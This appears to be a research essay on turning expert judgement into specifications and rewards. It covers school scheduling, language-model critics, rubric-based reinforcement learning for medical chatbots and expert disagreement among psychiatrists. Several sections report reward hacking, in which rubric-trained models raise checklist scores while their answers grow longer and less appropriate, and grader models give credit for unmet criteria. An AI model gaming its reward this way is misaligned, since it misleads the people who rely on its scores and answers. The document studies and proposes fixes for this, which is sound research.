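California's law gave San Francisco a deadline, and the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines. UVA Darden quotes Delarue calling it "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". Other districts have imposed new times without everyone's support. Philadelphia, for example, adopted three standard start times although principals felt blindsided, according to WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors*. An interactive tool is therefore not the only way to get a new schedule adopted.

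The San Francisco team also knew what had gone wrong in Boston. According to INFORMS, the team's tool let officials see how each choice would disrupt existing routines. The backlash in Boston had in effect revealed the missing objective, so some of the success in San Francisco may be due to that lesson rather than to the officials' exploration.

The method probably did help officials work out what they wanted. At 30 seconds a schedule, they could in principle look at 960 in an eight-hour day, compared with 16 at Boston's speed. They could also test an idea without waiting for a researcher to program it. The team's mathematical model of the collaboration suggests that reducing officials' dependence on researchers matters more than making either side faster. *Optimization Meets Participation*, on a project to design school attendance zones, gives a similar reason for working in rounds: people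 often struggle to state their preferences before they see feasible zones.

### Language models that revise the specification

A language model can take over some of the programmer's work by turning a complaint into a change to the objective. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation* on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. One language model ran the optimizer, and another played a parent, principal or official who criticized its schedules. The researchers used a model as the critic in every conversation because studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat.

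Each critic had a hidden scoring rule with up to three concerns: its own school's start time, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change from current times. It described these concerns in ordinary language, for example that mornings were hard for families. The model running the optimizer could then require or forbid a particular start time for a school, change a weight, cap one of the two district-wide measures, or remove an earlier constraint.

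Across 436 simulated critics, a full conversation produced a schedule with the highest possible score 65 percent of the time. A single exchange did so 17 percent of the time, or 26 percent when the critic was told to share everything at the start. Repeated criticism therefore uncovered preferences that critics left out even when they tried to state them all at first.

The quality of the criticism mattered too. Among critics who spoke vaguely, the success rate was 70 percent when a tool showed them which of their concerns a schedule failed to meet, but 44 percent when it showed them only whether the schedule was the best possible. Similarly, an agronomist helps the engineer much more by giving a reason for a rejection, such as "it will fall over", than by only saying "no".

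In roughly a third of the conversations, the critic stopped before reaching the best schedule and before the 20-turn limit, because it was satisfied or saw no way to make progress. An engineer watching such a loop might assume that the specification was complete because the objections had stopped.

These results are little evidence of whether repeated critique can find a limit that nobody has thought of. All three concerns were already quantities in the optimizer's model, so the conversation only had to reveal their importance and thresholds. A parent with children at two schools might object to the gap between their start times. None of the four operations could add that gap as a quantity, although the model could work around this by fixing both schools' times. A general-purpose chatbot that wrote its own code had more freedom but succeeded only 31 percent of the time. The main experiments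 used GPT-4.1, and the gap between the designs narrowed with newer models.

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) also uses models as critics, in this case of reward code for teams of robots. A language model writes a reward function, and the robots train on it with RL. A second model, which can interpret images, judges from snapshots and measurements whether the robots succeeded. If they failed, a model examines how each part of the reward changed during training and gives written advice, which a language model uses to rewrite the code.

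In one example, two robot arms had to lift a pot by 5 centimetres while keeping it level, but they never lifted it high enough. The advice was that the reward for lifting was too weak compared with the reward for balance. The revised code used the pot's height instead of its square, raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200 and cut the balance weight from 2 to 1. If the original lifting term was the weight times the squared height in metres, these changes raised the lifting reward for a successful lift from 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 to 200 × 0.05 = 10. The arms then completed the lift.

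Choi and colleagues report that their system learned coordination that standard methods struggled with, and that the behaviour learned for a pair of walking robots also worked on real machines. In their experiments, three revisions per stage were enough. However, the revision in the pot example corrected the weight of a goal that was in the task description from the start. A vision model can see that a pot is still on the table, but these experiments don't test whether it would notice a limit that only a specialist knows.

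### What the loop costs

The most obvious drawback of repeated critique is the expert time it takes. If the agronomist needs ten minutes to judge a plan, the 300 acceptances mentioned earlier would take 50 hours. The engineer can save time by showing only plans that differ noticeably from ones the agronomist has accepted, and by checking stated limits automatically. The critique also needs to come from the right people. Boston's survey had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students, so even a long series of surveys could have kept missing the same objections.

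Tired experts may start to accept plans that they would have rejected an hour earlier, and the engineer can mistake the lack of objections for progress. We can't learn how often this happens from simulated critics. One way to check is to slip in a plan that the expert has already rejected. If the expert now accepts it, either their attention has lapsed or they have changed their mind, and the engineer should find out which before trusting the other recent acceptances.

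The first proposal can also pull an expert's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, even when they had important information that the algorithm lacked. An agronomist who gave equal weight to a private judgement of 150 kilograms and a proposal of 175 would answer 162.5, and the engineer would record too high a ceiling.

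Asking for the agronomist's own rate before showing the plan would avoid some of this. In the same experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the bias. Listing the inputs suits a critique loop particularly well, because an agronomist who reads a list that omits lodging may notice the missing limit before seeing any plan.

Finally, the constraints that experts add can conflict. *Optimization Meets Participation* notes that imposing everyone's ideal constraints on school zones often leaves no feasible plan. This also happened at times in the cooling experiments. Suppose the agronomist has added, in different rounds, a maximum of 60 kilograms in any three weeks, no spreading before 1 April and none after 10 May. These limits allow at most two full doses, or 120 kilograms. If the agronomist then asks for at least 140 kilograms to meet a miller's protein requirement, no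 plan satisfies all four limits.

Software can identify a small set of limits that can't all be met at once, and the agronomist can say which one they would relax first. If the reason recorded in step 3 for the ban before 1 April was that the ground is usually too wet, the engineer can replace the date with a soil moisture limit, which would allow a third dose in a dry March.

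## Can checklists written by experts train language models?

Unlike a nitrogen plan, which is a short list of numbers, a chatbot's answer to a worried parent is free text, and no formula can measure its quality. Developers increasingly score such answers with a rubric, a checklist in which each criterion has a point value. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets, and RL trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Rubrics suit experts, who can write a limit in ordinary words, such as "does not suggest a dose before asking about kidney disease", without needing an engineer to build a simulator to calculate it.

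### From checklist to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this reward for an answer to a question with k criteria:

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues call this scoring method explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The model wrote 16 answers to every question, and GRPO, the training method described earlier, made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

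The main test was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each conversation has its own criteria, some of which carry negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. The score is the points earned, less any penalties, divided by the most an answer could earn.

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o turn reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions into rubrics, then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When a grader considered the whole rubric and gave one overall score, the trained model scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than when it was trained on a grader's plain rating out of 10. Using the same generic checklist for every question worked less well because it missed what each question needed. Rubric training can raise scores on physicians' checklists, but a higher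 score doesn't always mean a better answer.

### Ten easy points against five hard ones

Suppose a rubric for a chatbot's reply to someone with chest pain gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point each for ten easier things, such as mentioning common causes or advising them to rest. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but does everything else scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that includes the ambulance and three of the others scores 8/15, or 0.53. RL would push the model towards the first answer.

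A criterion that nothing should outweigh needs more points than all the others combined. In this example, the ambulance criterion needs more than 7 points for the second answer to win, and more than 10 for an answer that includes the ambulance to always beat one that leaves it out.

The same thing can happen with a real rubric. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that recommends the full 780 can earn 10 points, with 5 for the formula, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting a test result. It avoids a penalty by mentioning the risk of overcorrection. An answer that just recommends 150, to avoid correcting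 too fast, earns 9 points, with 5 for the dose and 4 for the reason.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training with checklists affects Qwen3-4B's answers to medical questions. It reports two HealthBench scores. Rubric coverage, which most papers report, is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that weren't used in training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the decision right for the person asking, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

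| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
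| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model's answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text. Limiting the answers made them 42 percent shorter but barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. That fits the arithmetic above, since these medical rubrics have around 30 criteria and even a tripled weight is usually far less than the rest combined.

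ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the ambulance and the three other things in the second chest-pain answer form one group worth 8 points, and the remaining seven form another worth 7. The right answer, which includes the ambulance, now scores 8/15, and the one without it scores 7/15. The model trained with ProRubric answered the fever question in about half the length and met both criteria.

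The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all these answers and also wrote ProRubric's groups. Using groups written by a different model changed appropriateness by less than two points. The models ranked in a similar order under a second grader from another company, but the benefit was smaller. Appropriateness was 14.4 for the weighted sum, 20.3 for ProRubric and 33.7 for the untrained model.

Both graders still found the untrained model the most appropriate of the three. It wrote short, cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria but were less likely to bury the important advice. When the graders compared whole answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric's model was better than the untrained one.

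A much simpler method beat them all on appropriateness. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate example answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric, but the fine-tuned model did worse on multiple-choice exams in medicine and science. Picking the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of RL do, which may be why it did less damage, although the quality of the examples probably mattered too.

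### Is the sum at fault, or the list?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal a few months earlier and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with a strong grader, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they weren't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

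Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding something or being verifiably correct. On HealthBench, the shares were about 76 and 23 percent. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but would struggle to list all the ways it could mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their reward was also a weighted sum, so their results fit either explanation.

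The experiments in the table separate the two explanations better. To test whether the sum is at fault, the researchers regrouped the same criteria without changing their wording. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the weighted sum. To test whether the list is at fault, they kept the weighted sum and added a criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This recovered 8.2 points. ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered 17.1 points, about the sum of the two separate gains. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but even with both changes the model remains 11 points below where it started. The second test somewhat favors the missing-criteria explanation, because the added criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures.

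Another experiment in the same paper needed no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 100. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all, since no criterion ruled the test out. With the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but the unnecessary test still lowered it by only 1.4. Anyone who writes a rubric could run a check like this. An agronomist could edit good fertilizer advice so that it breaks a limit they care about, and see whether the score falls.

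Both studies trained models on rubrics from RubricHub, which language models generated, so neither directly shows what happens with criteria written by experts. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench itself. The training reward rose, but the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. Physician-written criteria therefore don't prevent reward hacking, though the weaker graders used in training contributed to it here.

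### Errors that no criterion mentions

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics detect a medical error. They used another model to insert a single error into each of a set of answers from OpenAI's o3 model, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers. In 80 percent of their reviews, they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

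On all three medical benchmarks, the rubric most often gave the same score with and without the error. Farrow and colleagues reported the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so a useless rubric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. HealthBench got 0.599. A newer version for professionals, with about 2 criteria per question instead of 11, did little better than chance.

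HealthBench's rubrics favoured the original answer in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. They did better with errors that a physician would anticipate, such as telling someone with an urgent problem to wait. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest to detect, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change treatment. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. A physician writing criteria for an answer about a common painkiller might well leave out the maximum dose, because no colleague would get it wrong by that much. This is another case of Collins's mismatched saliences.

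Criteria that state specific facts do help. In a separate test with pairs of correct and incorrect answers, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 percent. Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each of their error types. These criteria caught 90.6 percent of invented evidence and 61.8 percent of treatment errors, but they flagged some real studies as invented, especially recent ones. A rubric writer would also have to know in advance which kinds of error to look for.

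Another option is to check an answer's claims against the web. In pairs where the rubric gave both answers the same score, this caught about 78 percent of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55 percent of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of the flagged claims were actually wrong. Web checking might be more useful for deciding which answers a physician should read than as part of a reward.

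### How well models grade

Everything so far depends on a model judging whether an answer meets a criterion. The usual benchmark is how well physicians agree with each other. Their agreement is far from perfect, and among psychiatrists it is low. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6 percent of items. Researchers often measure agreement with balanced F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing. On a small English sample, physicians scored 0.728 against each other, and the model graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports scores of 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's own test of graders.

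Those averages make model graders look nearly as good as physicians, or better, but they can hide weaknesses on some kinds of response. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. Agreement between physicians also depends on which model's answers they grade. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, physicians agreed poorly on about 6 percent of cases for the three models whose answers were easiest to agree on, and on more than 28 percent for two others.

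Training makes grading errors worse because RL steers the model toward answers that the grader misjudges. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a grader and compared its judgments with those of a panel of three stronger models. Before training, it agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, all three panel members rejected 39 percent at first and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A better grader is therefore worth using, but even a good one marks some criteria as met when they aren't.

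Fan and Yoon directly measured how often graders give unearned credit. They took 1,000 answers that the training grader had judged to meet a criterion and deleted whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. In one example, the criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the grader accepted an answer that only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

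The most common grading mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. This is a concern for ProRubric, which joins criteria together, because the more parts an item has, the more chances the grader has to overlook one. Grading whole answers doesn't avoid the problem. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that noticed both answers had failed an essential requirement, then picked the one that met more of the other items. The grader let those items make up for the failed requirement, which is the trade-off ProRubric removes from the scoring formula.

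### Three repairs

ProRubric ends each group with a failure clause, which describes an error, such as delaying urgent care, that loses an answer all the group's points. In the test on edited answers, these clauses increased the penalty for an unnecessary high-risk test from 1.4 points to 5.8. The evidence from training is weaker, because removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. A language model wrote the clauses, and an expert might write better ones. For fertilizer advice, the agronomist could add "fails if the season's total exceeds 150 kilograms on this field".

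A failure clause still isn't a hard limit, because the groups' points are added together. In one ProRubric rubric, for a car accident victim with neck and abdominal pain, the group for recognizing an emergency is worth 59 of 233 points. An answer that never recommended urgent care but satisfied the other three groups would score 0.75. Putting every criterion in one group would prevent that, and some benchmarks count a task as passed only if every criterion holds. On one that *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites, the best model passes 30.8 percent of tasks. But as a training reward, all-or-nothing scoring gives the model little to learn from. In a test of ProRubric with a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers, and GRPO learns nothing from such sets.

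Consensus rubrics are meant to remove bad criteria. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three models propose criteria independently and a fourth keep only those that all three supported. On the hardest part of HealthBench, a small model trained on consensus rubrics scored 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 when a single model wrote the rubrics. In a blinded comparison, two medical experts also rated the consensus criteria more clinically relevant. Subtracting a point for a wrong claim, instead of treating it like a missing one, raised the score to 36.4. But a correct point can still offset a wrong claim, so an answer with two correct points and one wrong claim scores the same as an answer with one correct point and no wrong claims.

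Zhu and colleagues' main result uses a form of rubric coverage, which rose in the other studies as answers got worse. Their model also improved on average across six medical benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring. Consensus would discard a tacit constraint that only one of the three had thought of, which was also the drawback of merging surgical interviews.

To fix this, Fan and Yoon adapt the rubric during training. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing, without letting an optional item outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location".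 It keeps a revision only if the original requirement hasn't changed and grading agrees better with a set of reference judgements. The method scored 6 to 20 points higher than ordinary training on a test of questions about medical research, but only about 3 points higher on the hardest part of HealthBench. Because it preserves the original requirements, the method can clarify the expert's criteria but isn't designed to find one that the expert forgot.

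### Experts or models as authors

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, but a model may be able to write them instead. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on each kind of rubric and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 34.8 percent with physicians' rubrics, 35.9 percent with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0 percent with rubrics that a model wrote without them. A model can apparently turn an expert's knowledge into a checklist about as well as the expert can, once that knowledge is in a reference answer. Reference answers won't include limits that the expert never writes down.

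Other comparisons favour people more strongly, especially on the kinds of criteria that matter most for constraints. In Zhang and colleagues' study, model graders chose between pairs of answers to general questions. The researchers had selected hard pairs, in which the worse answer often looked better. The graders were right about 58 percent of the time with their own rubrics and about 85 percent with rubrics written by people. The gap was widest for safety, where one grader went from 25 to 91 percent. Models' rubrics tended to omit the need to refuse or to admit that a task was impossible. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than models' own, mainly because people tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague.

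*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly its rubrics and physicians' rubrics rank eight models' answers to a medical question. The best method's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.388 with the physicians' rubrics, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training a small model on the method's rubrics still raised its HealthBench score by about 20 percent. A rubric can apparently be a useful reward even if it often ranks answers differently than physicians would.

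Physicians' rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the example answers physicians had written for HealthBench didn't score highly on its rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4 percent, lower than models trained with any of the RL methods. Perhaps the physicians wrote their answers in a hurry, or perhaps they listed everything an answer could usefully include and sensibly left most of it out of their own. If the second explanation is right, even a faithful expert checklist rewards longer answers than the expert would give.

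Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review rubrics drafted by a model. Reading a draft may not reveal what it omits, so the expert should also see bad answers that score well. Rubricon already automates a version of this step. One model writes deliberately poor answers that the draft might not penalize, another points out their defects without seeing the rubric, and the program turns those defects into new criteria. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step did. An expert could replace the second model, making the process a critique loop.

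## What should be done when experts disagree?

Most of the methods so far turn the judgement of one expert, or the combined judgement of several, into a single specification. When experts disagree, someone has to decide whose limits go into it. Two agronomists might set the nitrogen ceiling for the same wheat field at 150 and 180 kilograms, and they may find out who was right after the next wet summer. Clinicians who disagree about a chatbot's replies to distressed people rarely find out, although developers already use their ratings to train and evaluate models.

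### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, potential harm and how clearly the model explained its limits.

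Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or random error. The coefficient ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (explaining the model's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

The coefficient can be low because raters disagree or because the answers are too alike. If raters and error add 0.3 to the variance of the scores, the coefficient is 0.25 when real differences between answers add 0.1, and 0.75 when they add 0.9. The psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, so many of the answers may have been similarly good. That can't explain the scores for boundaries, though, where one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave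 163 of those a 2.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could make them close the chat. Rater C emphasized cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer included an explicit statement that the model was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if the answer wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help.

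Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. But a better rubric might remove some of it. In theirs, a 2 on boundaries means that the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C could give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and A could give it a 4 for its restraint. If the rubric had separate items for whether the answer contained a disclaimer and whether it needed one, the two would probably have agreed on the first and disagreed only on the second.

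Jafari and colleagues also seem to misread C's scores. They write that C saw the answers as more harmful than the others did, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. But in the rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the answers safer than the others did.

The paper also reports that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The six most disputed answers were all about these topics, but the averages support the claim less well. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from one another by an average of 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, though it is probably not due to chance.

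Three raters are enough to show that trained specialists using the same rubric can disagree this much, so a developer shouldn't assume agreement without measuring it. But three are too few to tell how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Only one rater held each outlook, so we can't separate the outlook's effect from that rater's general strictness. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement could come from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

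An engineer should ask the same expert twice before concluding that two experts differ on principle, because one expert's scores can change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals, and some proposals got a second score from the same expert about three months later. Only 37.5 percent of the second scores matched the first, and the rest differed by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

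### When experts agree better

Several other studies use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and is usually close to the intraclass correlation coefficient.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person offers another support. The experts answered 21 questions, and their agreement had a median kappa of 0.58. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters judge 60 chatbot answers to people who were venting or asking for advice. The raters first marked whether the answer showed a behaviour, then how strongly. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether models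 gave in to simulated emergency patients.

| Question about the answer | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model give in to the patient? | *SycoEval-EM* | 0.94 |
| Does it soothe the person? | Chi and colleagues | 0.80 |
| How much practical advice does it give? | Kumar and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | Kumar and colleagues | 0.76 |
| Does it endorse the person's view of events or of other people? | Chi and colleagues | 0.40 |
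| Does it communicate an understanding of their feelings? | Kumar and colleagues | 0.29 |
| How clear is it about the model's limits? | Jafari and colleagues | 0.09 (intraclass) |

Experts mostly agree on what an answer visibly does, and agree less when they have to infer an intention or an effect. The last row fits this pattern even though a disclaimer is easy to see, because the psychiatrists also had to judge how much of a disclaimer was enough. Agreement also varies between medical tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed on 92 percent of scores for one set of diagnostic cases and 67 percent for another.

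The choice of examples also raised some of these agreement figures, because people agree more easily about large differences. Kumar and colleagues picked most of their conversations to include both highly and poorly rated ones, and Chi and colleagues deliberately covered low and high levels of endorsement.

The most useful comparison with the psychiatrists is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), in which six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each. They reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that works for any number of raters. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot failed to provide crisis resources, and the most serious item decided the rating. They also trained together beforehand and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians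 can therefore agree about suicide risk under some conditions, but all six worked for the company that developed the test and may have shared its views from the start. About a quarter of the ratings weren't unanimous, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

Bentley and colleagues also showed their raters whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists saw one message and one answer. But raters who see whole conversations can still disagree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated complete simulated sessions without any joint practice. The intraclass coefficient for a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which covered how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change, because the simulated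 clients hardly resisted and the experts had little to judge.

None of these studies changed the task, the scale, the training or the context separately from the others, so we can't tell which matters most. An engineer could start with the wording of the question, which is the easiest to change.

Percentages of agreement can make experts look more united than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75 percent of answers. If each approves half of them, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. If each approves 80 percent, they would agree on 68 percent by chance, and kappa is only about 0.22. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement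 in HealthBench* (2026) reports disagreement on 22.5 percent of cases, a figure that can also make physicians look more united than they are, because they were answering a yes-or-no question and could often agree by chance.

### A reliable average that nobody holds

The usual response to disagreement is to average the scores. This does make them more stable. With r as the coefficient for one rater, the coefficient for the average of k raters is

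kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, averaging raised the figures from 0.20–0.26 to 0.79–0.84. By the same formula, averaging the scores of 42 psychiatrists would raise the figure for boundaries from 0.087 to 0.8. But a high value means only that another panel of similar experts would produce nearly the same average, which may be a score that no one on the panel agrees with. For example, psychiatrist A gave a 4 to 163 answers that C gave a 2. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive answer, and neither psychiatrist chose that description.

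An optimizer trained on two experts' average scores can even produce an answer that both reject. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they can't see the point of going on. A directive clinician wants the model to give a crisis number immediately. An exploratory clinician wants it to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and listen before it suggests anything. Each scores three possible answers out of 10 (the scores are made up) and would approve only those that get a 7 or higher.

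| Answer | Directive clinician | Exploratory clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the crisis number and urges the person to call | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts and invites the person to talk | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Asks vaguely how things are and mentions a helpline at the end | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The optimizer picks the third answer. The directive clinician rejects it because the helpline comes too late, and the exploratory clinician rejects it because it avoids the real question. If the engineer had recorded each clinician's pass mark, it would have been obvious that none of the three answers satisfied both, and the engineer could have asked the clinicians to write a fourth.

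### Ways to settle a disagreement

Discussion works best when one expert knows something the other doesn't. If the agronomist who says 150 explains that this variety has weak straw, the one who said 180 may change their mind. Jafari and colleagues object that discussion can't settle a difference in values, and that experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming to the group. Discussion also hides the original disagreement. In *JHealthBench-L*, reviewers settled the differences between two physicians' verdicts. The settled verdicts matched the two physicians' own with balanced F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.90, but the physicians matched each other at only 0.76. Anyone who saw only the settled verdicts would overestimate how much physicians agree. Experts should therefore write down their own judgements before they talk, as they do in the Sheffield method.

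When events later show who was right, an engineer can give more weight to the expert with the better record, for example by using Cooke's scores. This suits the agronomists' predictions about lodging, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot's answers, because a person may seek help months later for reasons unrelated to the answer. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so weights based on such predictions would mostly reflect luck. Predicting well also doesn't give an expert any special right to decide how much risk is acceptable.

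A developer could instead train a separate model for each school of thought, so that each gives consistent advice. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate anything. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, the developer can then favour experts whose approach fits. The developer of a general chatbot can't know in advance whether the next user will be in crisis, so someone still has to decide which model to use.

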